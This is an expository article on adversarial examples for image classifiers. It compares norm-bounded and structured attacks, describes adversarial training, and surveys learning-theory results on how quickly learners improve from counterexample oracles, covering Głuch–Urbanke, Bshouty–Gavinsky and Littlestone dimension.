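# Can structured adversarial examples, beyond small-norm perturbations, improve learning and robustness?

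## What is a structured adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer even though the correct answer is clear. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters the pixels of a correctly recognised photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model changes its answer. Szegedy and colleagues described such pictures in 2013, and most later work treats them as a security problem. They can also be used for teaching, because an adversarial example with its correct label is a counterexample to what the model has learned so far, and the model can train on it. Both theorems and experiments bear on how much this training helps, and on whether it helps more when the attacker can do more than make tiny changes to pixels.

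### Standard error and robust error

The models in question are mostly classifiers: functions $f$ that take an input $x$, such as an image, and return one label from a fixed list. Inputs and their correct labels $y$ come from a data distribution $D$, meaning whatever process produces the pictures or messages that the classifier will meet in use. The standard error of $f$ is the probability of a wrong answer on an unmodified input from $D$:

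$$\mathrm{err}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

Researchers estimate it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training.

Low standard error offers little protection against an attacker, who does not submit typical inputs. Any definite claim about an attacker requires a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The goal may be any error or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program past a malware detector. The attacker may know every parameter of the model (the white-box setting) or none of them, and perhaps have only a limited number of queries (the black-box setting). Capabilities are the changes that the attacker can make to an input. Carlini and colleagues want the threat model written down because a claim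 of robustness without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

Theorists pack the capabilities into one object, the perturbation set $U(x)$: the set of all inputs into which the attacker may turn $x$. The robust error of $f$ is then the probability that an input has at least one allowed perturbation that $f$ gets wrong. In the notation of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, lightly adapted,

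$$R_U(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(z)\neq y]\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One wrong $z$ anywhere in $U(x)$ is enough to count the whole input as an error. If $U(x)$ contains $x$ itself, as it normally does, the robust error cannot be smaller than the standard error.

Robust error is also much harder to measure than standard error. A few hundred random test inputs give a decent estimate of standard error, but robust error depends on the worst point in every $U(x)$, and an attack can miss a bad point that exists. Accuracy under attack, which most experiments report, is therefore an optimistic estimate of true robustness.

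### The norm ball

Most researchers take $U(x)$ to be a ball around $x$, meaning every input within a fixed distance of $x$, as measured by a norm. That distance is the attacker's budget, and an attack that must stay inside the ball is called norm-bounded. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), an overview of the field, lists three common norms. For images, $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images' pixel values, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 pixels and values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the usual $L_\infty$ budget is 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) still uses both figures.

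Researchers use small balls partly for convenience. Training procedures usually need an explicit $U$, as Montasser and colleagues point out, and a ball is easy to write down. If $z$ is close enough to $x$, it also has the same correct label, so nobody has to check. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited, but they think it is worth studying because a model that fails against it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), however, argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that defence papers had mostly studied toy games with no relation to any specific security concern. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which deals with models that turn images and instructions into actions, still describes the $L_\infty$-bounded attack as the field's standard threat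 model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means generating attacks on the current model during training and teaching the model the correct labels for them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)}L(\theta,z,y)\Big].$$

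Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and the loss $L$ grows as the model gives less weight to the correct label. The attacker tries to maximize the loss, and the learner adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the resulting loss.

In one training step on MNIST, the program draws a batch of labelled digits and moves each to a random starting point inside its ball. Then, 40 times, it computes how the loss varies with each pixel, shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any pixel more than 0.3 from its original value back to that limit. This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacked digits keep their original labels, and the program takes one ordinary gradient step on $\theta$ to lower the loss on them. It then attacks the next batch using the updated model.

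A training step on the attacked digits might not lower the maximum loss, since the worst perturbation may be different after the step. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does for smooth losses, if the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on observing that the loss under attack kept falling during training. On MNIST, a normally trained network classified 99.2% of the clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of the clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack in their tests.

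### A shift of one pixel

All of this assumes that a small distance means the same content and a large one means different content. Suppose an MNIST-sized image shows a crude figure 1, a single white stroke on black, 28 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel turns 28 pixels from white to black and another 28 from black to white, so 56 pixels change by the full range. The $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{56}\approx 7.5$ and the $L_\infty$ distance is 1, more than three times the usual budget of 0.3. Yet the digit is the same, and most people would not notice the move.

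Enlarging the ball until it includes the shift would require an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, and a ball of that size contains every possible image. Smaller budgets also cause problems. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports attempts to retrain the MNIST network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, and training failed for every budget above 0.3.

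The $L_2$ norm does no better. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for close pairs of digits from different classes and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart, less than half the length of the one-pixel shift. Any $L_2$ ball large enough to include the shift can therefore also include digits from another class. The two norms also rank perturbations differently by size. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ distance of $0.3\times 28=8.4$, which is larger than that of the shift, yet the resulting image is still inside the standard $L_\infty$ ball.

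### What else can limit an attacker

A structured attack has a limit other than a small norm ball. It needs some limit because an attacker without one could find a single input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it every time, as Głuch and Urbanke (2021) explain in *Adversarial Robustness*. Much of the literature calls structured attacks "unrestricted", which is a little misleading because the altered input must still keep the meaning of the original, as *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) stresses. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, use "structured" more narrowly for attacks within balls of less common norms, one of which produces something like blur.

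Other limits matter in practice. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, since viewers will tolerate large changes as long as they can watch the fight. Many troublesome changes involve no attacker. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) mentions rain, fog and alterations that people make to a scene.

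The simplest structured attacks use a family of transformations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on MNIST. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and two shifts, so it can try a whole grid of combinations. The worst combination for each image reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10. Unlike in the norm-bounded case, following the gradient often ends at a poor local maximum, and the exhaustive grid search was a much stronger attack.

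A learned generator lets the attacker search a wider range of images. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a network that turns a random code and a desired label into a realistic image, then searched for codes whose images the target classifier gets wrong. These images have no original to take a label from, so five human raters judged each one and the majority decided its label.

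The attacker may control the semantic parameters of a scene, such as an object's position, its orientation and the lighting, instead of the finished image. The attack in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) changes the 3D pose of familiar objects. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker in this setting may rotate the object freely and need not keep the change small.

Głuch and Urbanke propose using the data distribution $D$ to limit the attacker. Their attacker looks at a classifier $f$ and returns inputs drawn from $D$, restricted to the region where $f$ is wrong. These inputs can be any distance from other inputs, as long as they are statistically indistinguishable from the mistakes $f$ would make anyway. Each one is a random counterexample, and a learner given them can need far fewer examples than one that sees only ordinary data.

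Norm limits were a stand-in for human judgement. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) turn that judgement into a testable definition. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must give it a different one, and people's average rating of how modified the image looks must be within a set tolerance of the average for untouched images. They showed 346 participants images from six published attacks, three that change colours and three that use image generators. All six failed the third condition. Claims that a structured attack is invisible therefore deserve some suspicion if the attack hasn't been tested on enough people.

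In a game, the rules limit the adversary's moves. An opponent of a Go program may make any legal move, including moves that no sensible player would try. There is no original position to stay close to, and the rules also determine who has won.

These kinds overlap, and structured attacks often still limit the size of the change, but measure it by something other than pixel differences. Engstrom and colleagues limit the angle of rotation. Fazlija and colleagues note that several recent attacks limit the norm of the change to an image generator's internal code, while the pixels can change freely. The more freedom an attack has, the less safe it is to assume that the correct label stays the same, and some structured attacks do change it.

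### Two possible gains

Training on structured attacks might lower the standard error, the robust error, both or neither, and evidence on one does not settle the other. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the larger network of Mądry and colleagues worse at recognising clean images, with a standard error of 12.7% compared with 4.8% after normal training. But the adversarially trained network reached 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, which was real progress in defence at the time.

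Training on structured attacks could give lower standard error than training on adversarial noise, because structured attacks produce inputs that a model may well be given, such as a digit shifted one pixel to the left or a bus seen from an odd angle. $D$ almost never yields a digit covered in adversarial noise, so training on such digits may not improve accuracy on ordinary ones.

To judge whether counterexamples speed up learning, we need to know how well a learner can do with ordinary examples. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a standard way to analyze this. The learner knows a class of candidate classifiers, called the hypothesis class, and receives random labelled examples from an unknown distribution $D$. Whatever $D$ is, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a classifier whose standard error is at most $\varepsilon$. In the realizable setting,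 some hypothesis in the class makes no errors.

The number of examples depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold classifier on a line labels a point positive if it is at least some number $t$. A threshold can make any single point positive or negative, but with two points, no threshold makes the left one positive and the right one negative, so $d=1$.

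Suppose a threshold learner places its threshold at the leftmost positive example so far. It then errs only on points between the true threshold and that example. Its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $m$ examples fell in a band of probability $\varepsilon$ just to the right of the true threshold, and the chance of this is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With about 95% confidence, the learner gets below 1% error with 300 examples and below 0.1% with about 3,000. Similarly, in the general realizable setting, about $d/\varepsilon$ random labelled examples suffice for error $\varepsilon$ at a fixed confidence. Random examples become less useful as the learner improves, because at an error of 0.1% only about one in a thousand falls where the learner is still wrong.

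## How much faster can a learner learn from samples of its own errors?

Suppose the threshold learner receives only random counterexamples. These all lie in the band between the true threshold and the learner's own, and the learner moves its threshold to each one as it arrives. Each move removes half of the band's probability on average. After $k$ counterexamples, the error is at most the product of $k$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and for $k=12$ that product is below 0.001 about 95% of the time. So twelve counterexamples reduce the error about as much as 3,000 random examples.

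Thresholds are an unusually easy case because this learner errs only by calling a positive point negative, so correcting a mistake never spoils a right answer. Most hypothesis classes have no such one-sided learner. But in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (NeurIPS 2021), Głuch and Urbanke prove that every class of finite VC dimension allows a speed-up of this general kind.

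### The oracle and the theorem

As in realizable PAC learning, the learner knows the class $H$ but not $D$ or the correct hypothesis, here called $g$. There are two labels, $-1$ and $+1$. The learner may submit any function $f$ to the oracle, including one outside $H$, and the oracle returns a random counterexample to it. For any set $A$ of inputs, the chance that the returned $x$ lies in $A$ is

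$$\Pr[x\in A]=\frac{\Pr_{D}[x\in A\ \text{and}\ f(x)\neq g(x)]}{\Pr_{D}[f(x)\neq g(x)]}.$$

If $f$ has no errors, the oracle reports that instead. With only two labels, the learner can infer that the correct one is the opposite of $f(x)$. The speed-up comes from the denominator. A single query returns a counterexample whether the error rate of $f$ is one in ten or one in a million, whereas random examples would expose the rarer error only once in a million draws on average.

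For every $\varepsilon$ below 1/32, every $\delta$, every class of VC dimension $d$ and every $D$, the algorithm of Głuch and Urbanke finds a function with standard error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using

$$O\big((d+\log(1/\delta))\,\log^{9}(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

queries, with logarithms to base 2. For some classes and distributions, a learner with random examples really does need order $d/\varepsilon$ of them. The theorem therefore compares guarantees that hold for all distributions. On a particular $D$, random examples may do much better than $d/\varepsilon$, and the authors acknowledge that the separation does not occur for every distribution.

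### Why the learner cannot simply halve its error

Suppose the learner has a hypothesis $h$ with error $\eta$. It asks for order $d$ counterexamples and looks for a hypothesis $h'$ in $H$ that labels all of them correctly. Such a hypothesis exists because $g$ is one. By the ordinary PAC bound, $h'$ is probably wrong on at most half of the region where $h$ is wrong. If the learner could use $h$ wherever $h$ is right and $h'$ wherever $h$ is wrong, its error would be at most $\eta/2$. Repeating this $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times would reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ with order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries.

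But the learner doesn't know where $h$ is wrong. If it did, it could reverse $h$'s answers there and make no errors.

The learner also can't just replace $h$ with $h'$. Suppose each hypothesis labels as positive either everything above some number or everything below it, which gives a class with VC dimension 2. Suppose also that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true positives are those above 0.5, and $h$ labels only those above 0.6 as positive. Then $h$ has an error of 10%, and every counterexample is a positive point between 0.5 and 0.6. An $h'$ that labels everything below 0.6 as positive fits all of these points, however many the learner collects, but is wrong on the other 90% of inputs.

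### Votes, limits and deliberate mistakes

The algorithm avoids this problem by training many hypotheses and combining their votes. Each input has a running total. The first hypothesis adds $+1$ or $-1$, and every later one adds $+2$ or $-2$, so the total is always odd and there are no ties. The sign of the total is the current answer, and its size measures confidence. The algorithm clips each total to stay between $-B$ and $B$, where $B$ is roughly proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

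Głuch and Urbanke start from an arbitrary hypothesis in $H$ and then repeat the following round:

1. Submit the current majority vote to the oracle and collect a batch of $m$ counterexamples.
2. For each odd number $v$ from 1 to $B$, make an altered version of the vote that gives the opposite answer on every input whose total is $v$ or $-v$. Submit it and collect another $m$ counterexamples.
3. Find a hypothesis in $H$ that fits all of these batches, and add it to the vote.

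The altered versions in step 2 are deliberately worse than the learner's real model. If the real vote is right about an input with total $v$ or $-v$, the altered vote is wrong, so the oracle can return that input. The learner can therefore get labelled inputs that its real model already gets right, which a counterexample oracle would never return if queried with the real model.

In the two-way threshold example, every total is $+1$ or $-1$ after the first hypothesis. If the next hypothesis were "positive below 0.6", its vote of $\pm2$ would override the first everywhere and raise the error from 10% to 90%. But the altered vote for $v=1$ reverses the first hypothesis on every input, so the oracle returns points from the 90% that the first hypothesis gets right. A hypothesis that fits both batches must be close to the truth on both regions.

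An altered query is useful only if the inputs the learner wants are common enough to appear in the batch. Let $R$ be the current error, and let $p$ be the probability of the group of inputs the vote gets right with a particular confidence $v$. The altered vote is wrong on the whole group and on other inputs with total probability at most $R$, so the group makes up at least $p/(R+p)$ of the batch. If $p$ is at least $R/B^4$, a batch of order $dB^4$ contains order $d$ inputs from the group, and the new hypothesis will probably be right on at least 15/16 of the group. In a given round, the new hypothesis may be wrong on less probable groups, but there are fewer than $B$ of them. Their total probability is therefore at most $R/B^3$, so misclassifying some of them does little damage.

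Without clipping, the vote could become wrong by a large margin on some inputs. In each round, the new hypothesis is right on at least 15/16 of the region where the current vote is wrong, but the remaining sixteenth might contain the same inputs round after round. As the other mistakes disappear, these inputs make up a growing share of the error, and new hypotheses must begin to get most of them right. By then, an unclipped total could be hundreds of votes on the wrong side. With clipping, $(B+1)/2$ consecutive correct votes are enough to correct the vote on any input.

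### Why the vote converges

The proof in Głuch and Urbanke's earlier version of the paper treats voting as probability mass moving along a line. Each input's position is the size of its vote total, with a minus sign if the overall vote is right and a plus sign if it is wrong. Each new vote moves the input two places, to the left if the new vote is correct and to the right if it is wrong. In every round, at least 15/16 of the misclassified mass moves left, and so does at least 15/16 of every sufficiently large group of correctly classified inputs.

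The error therefore plausibly shrinks, but correct inputs might keep crossing back over zero and becoming wrong again. The analysis rules this out using two quantities. The first is a weighted sum $W$, in which each wrong input has weight 1 and each correct input has weight $2^{-v}$, where $v$ is the confidence of the vote, so $W$ is never smaller than the error. The second is the average position $M$ of the wrong inputs, which clipping keeps between 1 and $B$.

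Until $W$ is small, each round either shrinks $W$ by a fraction of at least $1/(9B)$, or lowers $M$ by at least 1 while $W$ grows by a negligible fraction of order $1/B^3$. Since $M$ cannot fall below 1, $W$ must shrink at least once in every $B$ rounds. Reducing $W$ by a constant factor therefore takes order $B^2$ rounds. Reducing it from 1 to about $\varepsilon$ takes order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ such reductions, which is also order $B$, so order $B^3$ rounds suffice.

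This also explains the high power in the theorem. There are order $B^3$ rounds, each with order $B$ batches of order $dB^4$ counterexamples, for a total of order $dB^8$. Requiring every batch to succeed at once adds a small factor, which the ninth power in the theorem more than covers. The exponent was not optimised, in order to keep the algorithm simple and the proof clear.

The altered queries also make the procedure less like adversarial training. In each round, Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm submits one unaltered vote and $(B+1)/2$ altered ones, though they acknowledge only that the learner must "occasionally" submit an altered model instead of its current one. For a target error of 0.001, their formula gives $B=81$, or 41 altered submissions for each unaltered one. A real attacker would have to attack these deliberately worsened models, and do so in the same unbiased way.

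### Boosting a learner that VC theory describes badly

Neural networks often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and bounds based on the VC dimension $d$ then greatly overestimate how much data they need. If the theorem were only about $d$, it would have little bearing on these networks.

Głuch and Urbanke point out that their algorithm uses $d$ in only one place, to decide how many examples are enough for a moderately accurate new hypothesis. Any other learning algorithm $A$ can take over that step if it reaches an error of 1/16 on the inputs that the oracle supplies. The procedure then acts as a booster, which is a method that combines many moderately accurate hypotheses into a very accurate one. If $A$ needs $Q_A(\varepsilon,\delta)$ random examples for error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the boosted learner needs at most

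$$Q_A\!\left(\tfrac{1}{16},\ \frac{\delta}{\mathrm{polylog}(1/\varepsilon)}\right)\cdot \mathrm{polylog}(1/\varepsilon)$$

counterexamples, where polylog means some fixed power of the logarithm. It eventually beats $A$ on its own whenever the number of random examples that $A$ needs grows faster than that power as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The authors think that this is a reasonable thing to expect, since a learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ random examples just to see one of its remaining errors.

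The difficulty is that $A$ must reach an error of 1/16 on data that consists partly of inputs the earlier hypotheses got wrong. A network that classifies 94% of ordinary photographs correctly may do far worse on photographs that earlier networks misclassified. With a finite VC dimension, the PAC bound holds for every distribution, including these. For a neural network, reaching that error on such data is an extra assumption that needs checking.

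Wrong labels in the data would also do more harm here than in ordinary training. Suppose 1% of the labels in $D$ are wrong and the classifier's real error has fallen to 0.1%. An oracle that compares the classifier's answers with the recorded labels will then return about ten mislabelled inputs for every real mistake. The realizable setting rules out wrong labels, but large collections of photographs contain them. The theorem also counts only queries, not computing time, and finding a hypothesis that fits every example can be very slow for some classes.

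### An older result with a smaller exponent

Learning from counterexamples goes back to Angluin, who introduced equivalence queries in 1988. In her model, the learner proposes a hypothesis, and a teacher accepts it or returns a counterexample of the teacher's choice. According to *PExact = Exact Learning* (Owshanko and Gavinsky), Bshouty replaced that choice with a random draw in 1997. *Exploring Learnability Between Exact and PAC* (Bshouty et al., 2002) then allowed negligible error instead of requiring the learner to find the target exactly, which made the model applicable to infinite classes.

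The voting comes from boosting. Schapire showed in 1990 that a learner with a modest error rate $\alpha$ could train three hypotheses on suitably chosen data and take their majority vote, reducing the error to about $3\alpha^2$. An error of 10% becomes about 3%, and repeating the construction reduces it further.

Bshouty and Gavinsky combined the two lines of work in *PAC = PAExact and other Equivalent Models in Learning* (2002). They also wanted inputs that the learner already classified correctly, and got them in much the same way, by submitting the opposite of a hypothesis. Their first construction trains one hypothesis $h_1$, trains a second on an even mixture of counterexamples to $h_1$ and to its opposite, and trains a third on inputs where the first two disagree. The majority vote of the three reduces the error by a constant factor. But each repetition also multiplies the number of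 queries by a constant, so the total grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Głuch and Urbanke calculate that applying this method directly gives a bound no better than $d/\varepsilon$, and present their own algorithm as the remedy.

Their comparison leaves out the second construction in the same 2002 paper, which already avoids the problem. It works in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ stages, each of which halves the error. In each stage, the learner builds a branching program, a kind of flow chart that sends every input through a series of simple hypotheses to a final answer. The program has order $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ nodes. Each node needs $w$ training examples, where $w$ is the number that an ordinary learner needs for a fixed moderate accuracy, and each example costs at most order $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. The learner must also estimate how the two labels are balanced at each node. In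 total, Bshouty and Gavinsky need order

$$w\log^5(1/\varepsilon)+\log^6(1/\varepsilon)$$

queries, and they themselves put the VC dimension in place of $w$ for a learner that can find consistent hypotheses.

So an exponential improvement in $\varepsilon$ seems to have been available nineteen years earlier, and with a smaller exponent. The two results are not quite interchangeable, because the older algorithm estimates the balance of labels by submitting randomised hypotheses, which may label the same input differently on different occasions, and the oracle of Głuch and Urbanke accepts only fixed functions. Bshouty and Gavinsky also only sketch several of their proofs. The 2021 paper fully proves its result for the simpler oracle and states explicitly how the number of queries depends on $d$, but it does not seem to be the first to show a separation of this kind. Owshanko and Gavinsky mention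 a later manuscript by Bshouty with a simpler booster and a better error factor.

### How small the error must be before counterexamples win

"Exponential" describes how the number of examples grows as the target error shrinks, so the number can still be large at error rates that matter in practice. Ignoring constants, $\log^9(1/\varepsilon)$ is smaller than $1/\varepsilon$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $2^{-51}$, or 4 in $10^{16}$. A classifier that accurate could label a million images every second for 70 years and expect to make about one mistake, so an ordinary test set couldn't measure its error rate. Replacing the ninth power with the eighth moves the crossover only to about $2^{-44}$.

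The table gives the number of examples or queries as a multiple of $d$, again ignoring constants. The column for Bshouty and Gavinsky assumes $w=d$ and leaves out their second term, which is small when $d$ is large. The last column uses $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which Głuch and Urbanke believe is the true rate.

| Target error $\varepsilon$ | Random examples, $1/\varepsilon$ | Głuch and Urbanke, $\log^9(1/\varepsilon)$ | Bshouty and Gavinsky, $\log^5(1/\varepsilon)$ | Conjecture, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
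|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | $10^{9}$ | 98,000 | 10 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{6}$ | $5\times10^{11}$ | $3\times10^{6}$ | 20 |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{9}$ | $2\times10^{13}$ | $2\times10^{7}$ | 30 |
| $10^{-18}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{16}$ | $8\times10^{8}$ | 60 |

The constants make the algorithm even less efficient. For a target error of 0.001, $B=81$, and the algorithm takes on the order of $B^3$ rounds, or about 530,000. Each round has 42 batches, and each batch has more than 43 million times $d$ counterexamples. If the remaining unknown constants are set to 1, the total is nearly $10^{15}d$ queries, whereas $1{,}000d$ random examples would be enough.

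These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may need far fewer queries than the proof guarantees. But the theorem alone cannot explain why a learner with an error of 5% or 0.1% would benefit from counterexamples. The conjecture could explain it, because at an error of 0.001 the learner would need about $10d$ counterexamples instead of $1{,}000d$ random examples. An experiment might detect a difference of that size.

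### Is the conjectured rate plausible?

The threshold learner is one reason to take the conjecture seriously. Its class has $d=1$, and the learner needs about $1+\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ random counterexamples on average, or about 8 for an error of 0.001.

A more general reason comes from counting the mistakes of a learner that receives ordinary random examples one at a time. Suppose that it predicts each label before seeing it, and that its error after $t$ examples is about $d/t$, the best that the PAC bound allows in general. It makes at most $d$ mistakes on the first $d$ examples. Its chance of a mistake on each later example is about $d/t$, and adding these chances up to $t=d/\varepsilon$ gives about $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ further mistakes. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, it sees $1{,}000d$ examples but gets only about $8d$ of them wrong. If it could learn as well from only the examples it got wrong,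 the conjecture would follow.

But this learner also remembers the examples that it got right, which stop it from fixing one mistake by making another. An oracle of counterexamples doesn't supply such examples unless the learner submits altered models. For the one-at-a-time setting, Bshouty and Gavinsky cite a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) that needs only order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, but takes doubly exponential computing time. A faster method by the same three needs order $d\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. Głuch and Urbanke suspect that their kind of algorithm will not get below $d\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ and that proving the conjecture will require a new kind. They also leave a matching lower bound open, and neither it nor the conjectured upper bound appears to have a published proof yet.

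In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) instead measure the difficulty of a class by its Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that a worst-case opponent can force on the best sequential learner. For a finite class, they prove that a learner can finish after an expected number of random counterexamples at most proportional to this dimension. Their learner must be proper, meaning that every hypothesis it submits belongs to the class, so it could not use a majority vote. The result also covers some other ways of choosing counterexamples.

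For thresholds on a grid of 1,000 points, the Littlestone dimension is about $\log 1{,}000$, or 10, which agrees with the conjectured rate for $d=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. For thresholds on the whole number line, the Littlestone dimension is infinite and the finite-class bound gives no information. However, the VC dimension is still 1, and a dozen counterexamples are enough for an error of 0.1%.

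Even a small Littlestone dimension doesn't help if the class is infinite and the learner must find the target exactly. In an example from Braverman and colleagues, each hypothesis labels one whole number positive and all others negative, and the number $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. The Littlestone dimension is 1, but if the target is a very large number, almost every counterexample is the number the learner just guessed, which rules out only that guess and leaves infinitely many possibilities. No fixed number of queries is enough for all targets. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) obtains a finite expected number of queries by drawing the target at random as well. A learner that can tolerate a small error and may submit functions outside the class can simply label every number negative, which is wrong only on the target.

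## Does it matter who chooses the counterexample?

Głuch and Urbanke's oracle draws its counterexamples at random. An attacker may instead choose ones that teach the learner as little as possible, while a helpful teacher would look for the most informative ones. The table shows how much the choice can matter for thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, giving the number of answers a learner needs for an error of 0.1%.

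| Who or what chooses | What the learner must know | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent | The class | No finite number is enough |
| An opponent | The class, and that inputs are uniform | 9 |
| A random draw from the learner's mistakes | The class | About 8 on average |
| A rule: the closest point with the opposite label | The class and the rule | 1 |

If the opponent may return any point the learner's function gets wrong, and the learner does not know $D$, then no number of queries guarantees any useful accuracy. At each stage, the answers so far leave an interval in which the true threshold could lie. The opponent picks a point inside that interval and returns it with the opposite label to the one the learner's function gives it. Some threshold always fits this answer, and a smaller interval remains in which the opponent can do the same again. However many queries the learner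 makes, $D$ could put almost all of its probability on one point in the remaining interval, and the learner's latest function could be wrong there.

A learner that knows the inputs are uniform can propose the midpoint of the remaining interval. Every counterexample lies between the proposed threshold and the true one, so it shows which side the true threshold is on and removes at least half of the interval. The opponent's best reply is a point right beside the midpoint, which removes barely more than half. After nine counterexamples, the interval is at most 1/512 long, and its midpoint is within 1/1,024 of the true threshold. In general, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ counterexamples are enough.

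The learner that keeps its threshold at the leftmost positive example does about as well with random counterexamples, without any information about $D$. It would make almost no progress against the opponent, because the opponent could always return a positive point just left of the current threshold.

Under the closest-point rule, the learner submits an input instead of a classifier, and the oracle returns the input's label and the closest point with the opposite label. For a threshold classifier, that point is the threshold itself, whichever input the learner submits.

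### The Littlestone dimension

The opponent's strategy against thresholds also works against other classes, and the Littlestone dimension measures how long it can last. Its definition uses binary trees with an input at every branching point and one branch for each label. A hypothesis follows a path down such a tree by labelling each input it reaches. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom is followed by some hypothesis in the class.

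For thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 7, the tree has 4 at the top, 2 and 6 on the second level, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 on the third. Each of its eight paths matches one of the eight possible thresholds, so the dimension is 3. On a continuous interval there is always another point between any two, so the tree can go on forever and the dimension is infinite.

The VC dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which all nodes at the same level have the same input, so it cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension. Each path requires a different hypothesis, so a finite class $H$ has Littlestone dimension at most $\log|H|$.

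*Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) presents Littlestone's result that a learner that may submit any function needs exactly $d+1$ queries in the worst case, where $d$ is the dimension. The opponent can force this many by walking down the tree, each time returning the next input with the label that the learner did not give it. After $d$ counterexamples, the learner still needs one more query to submit the right answer.

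To do no worse than this, the learner takes each input $x$ and splits the hypotheses that fit all the answers so far into those that label $x$ positive and those that label it negative. It predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the full dimension $d$, because joining their trees under $x$ would make a tree of depth $d+1$. Every counterexample therefore leaves the learner with a group of lower dimension.

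### When every guess must come from the class

A proper learner, which may submit only hypotheses from the class, can need many more rounds in the worst case than an improper learner. Suppose each hypothesis labels exactly one of $n$ inputs positive. This class of singletons has a Littlestone dimension of 1, but Braverman and colleagues show that an opponent can force a proper learner to take $n-1$ rounds. If the learner guesses that input 3 is positive, the opponent can return input 3 and say that it is negative, which rules out only that guess. An improper learner can instead submit the function that labels every input negative. The only possible counterexample is then the target's positive input, which identifies the target.

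One reason to require proper learning, as Braverman and colleagues point out, is that updating a deployed model usually means changing the parameters of a fixed architecture, which keeps the learner inside one class. A majority vote can also produce an invalid answer. Suppose the possible answers are rankings of three items, and the surviving candidates are ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority places A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking.

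*Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) bounds how much the restriction to proper learners can increase mistakes against an opponent. The bound depends on a second number $K$, the smallest number such that whenever no hypothesis in the class fits a set of labelled examples, some $K$ or fewer of those examples already rule out the whole class. For singletons $K=n$, because only the full list of $n$ negative labels excludes every hypothesis. A proper learner can keep its mistakes to order $dK\log K$, but an opponent can always force at least $K-1$. A learner can reduce its mistakes to order $d$ without going far outside the class, by taking majority votes among a limited number of hypotheses, where the limit depends only on the class.

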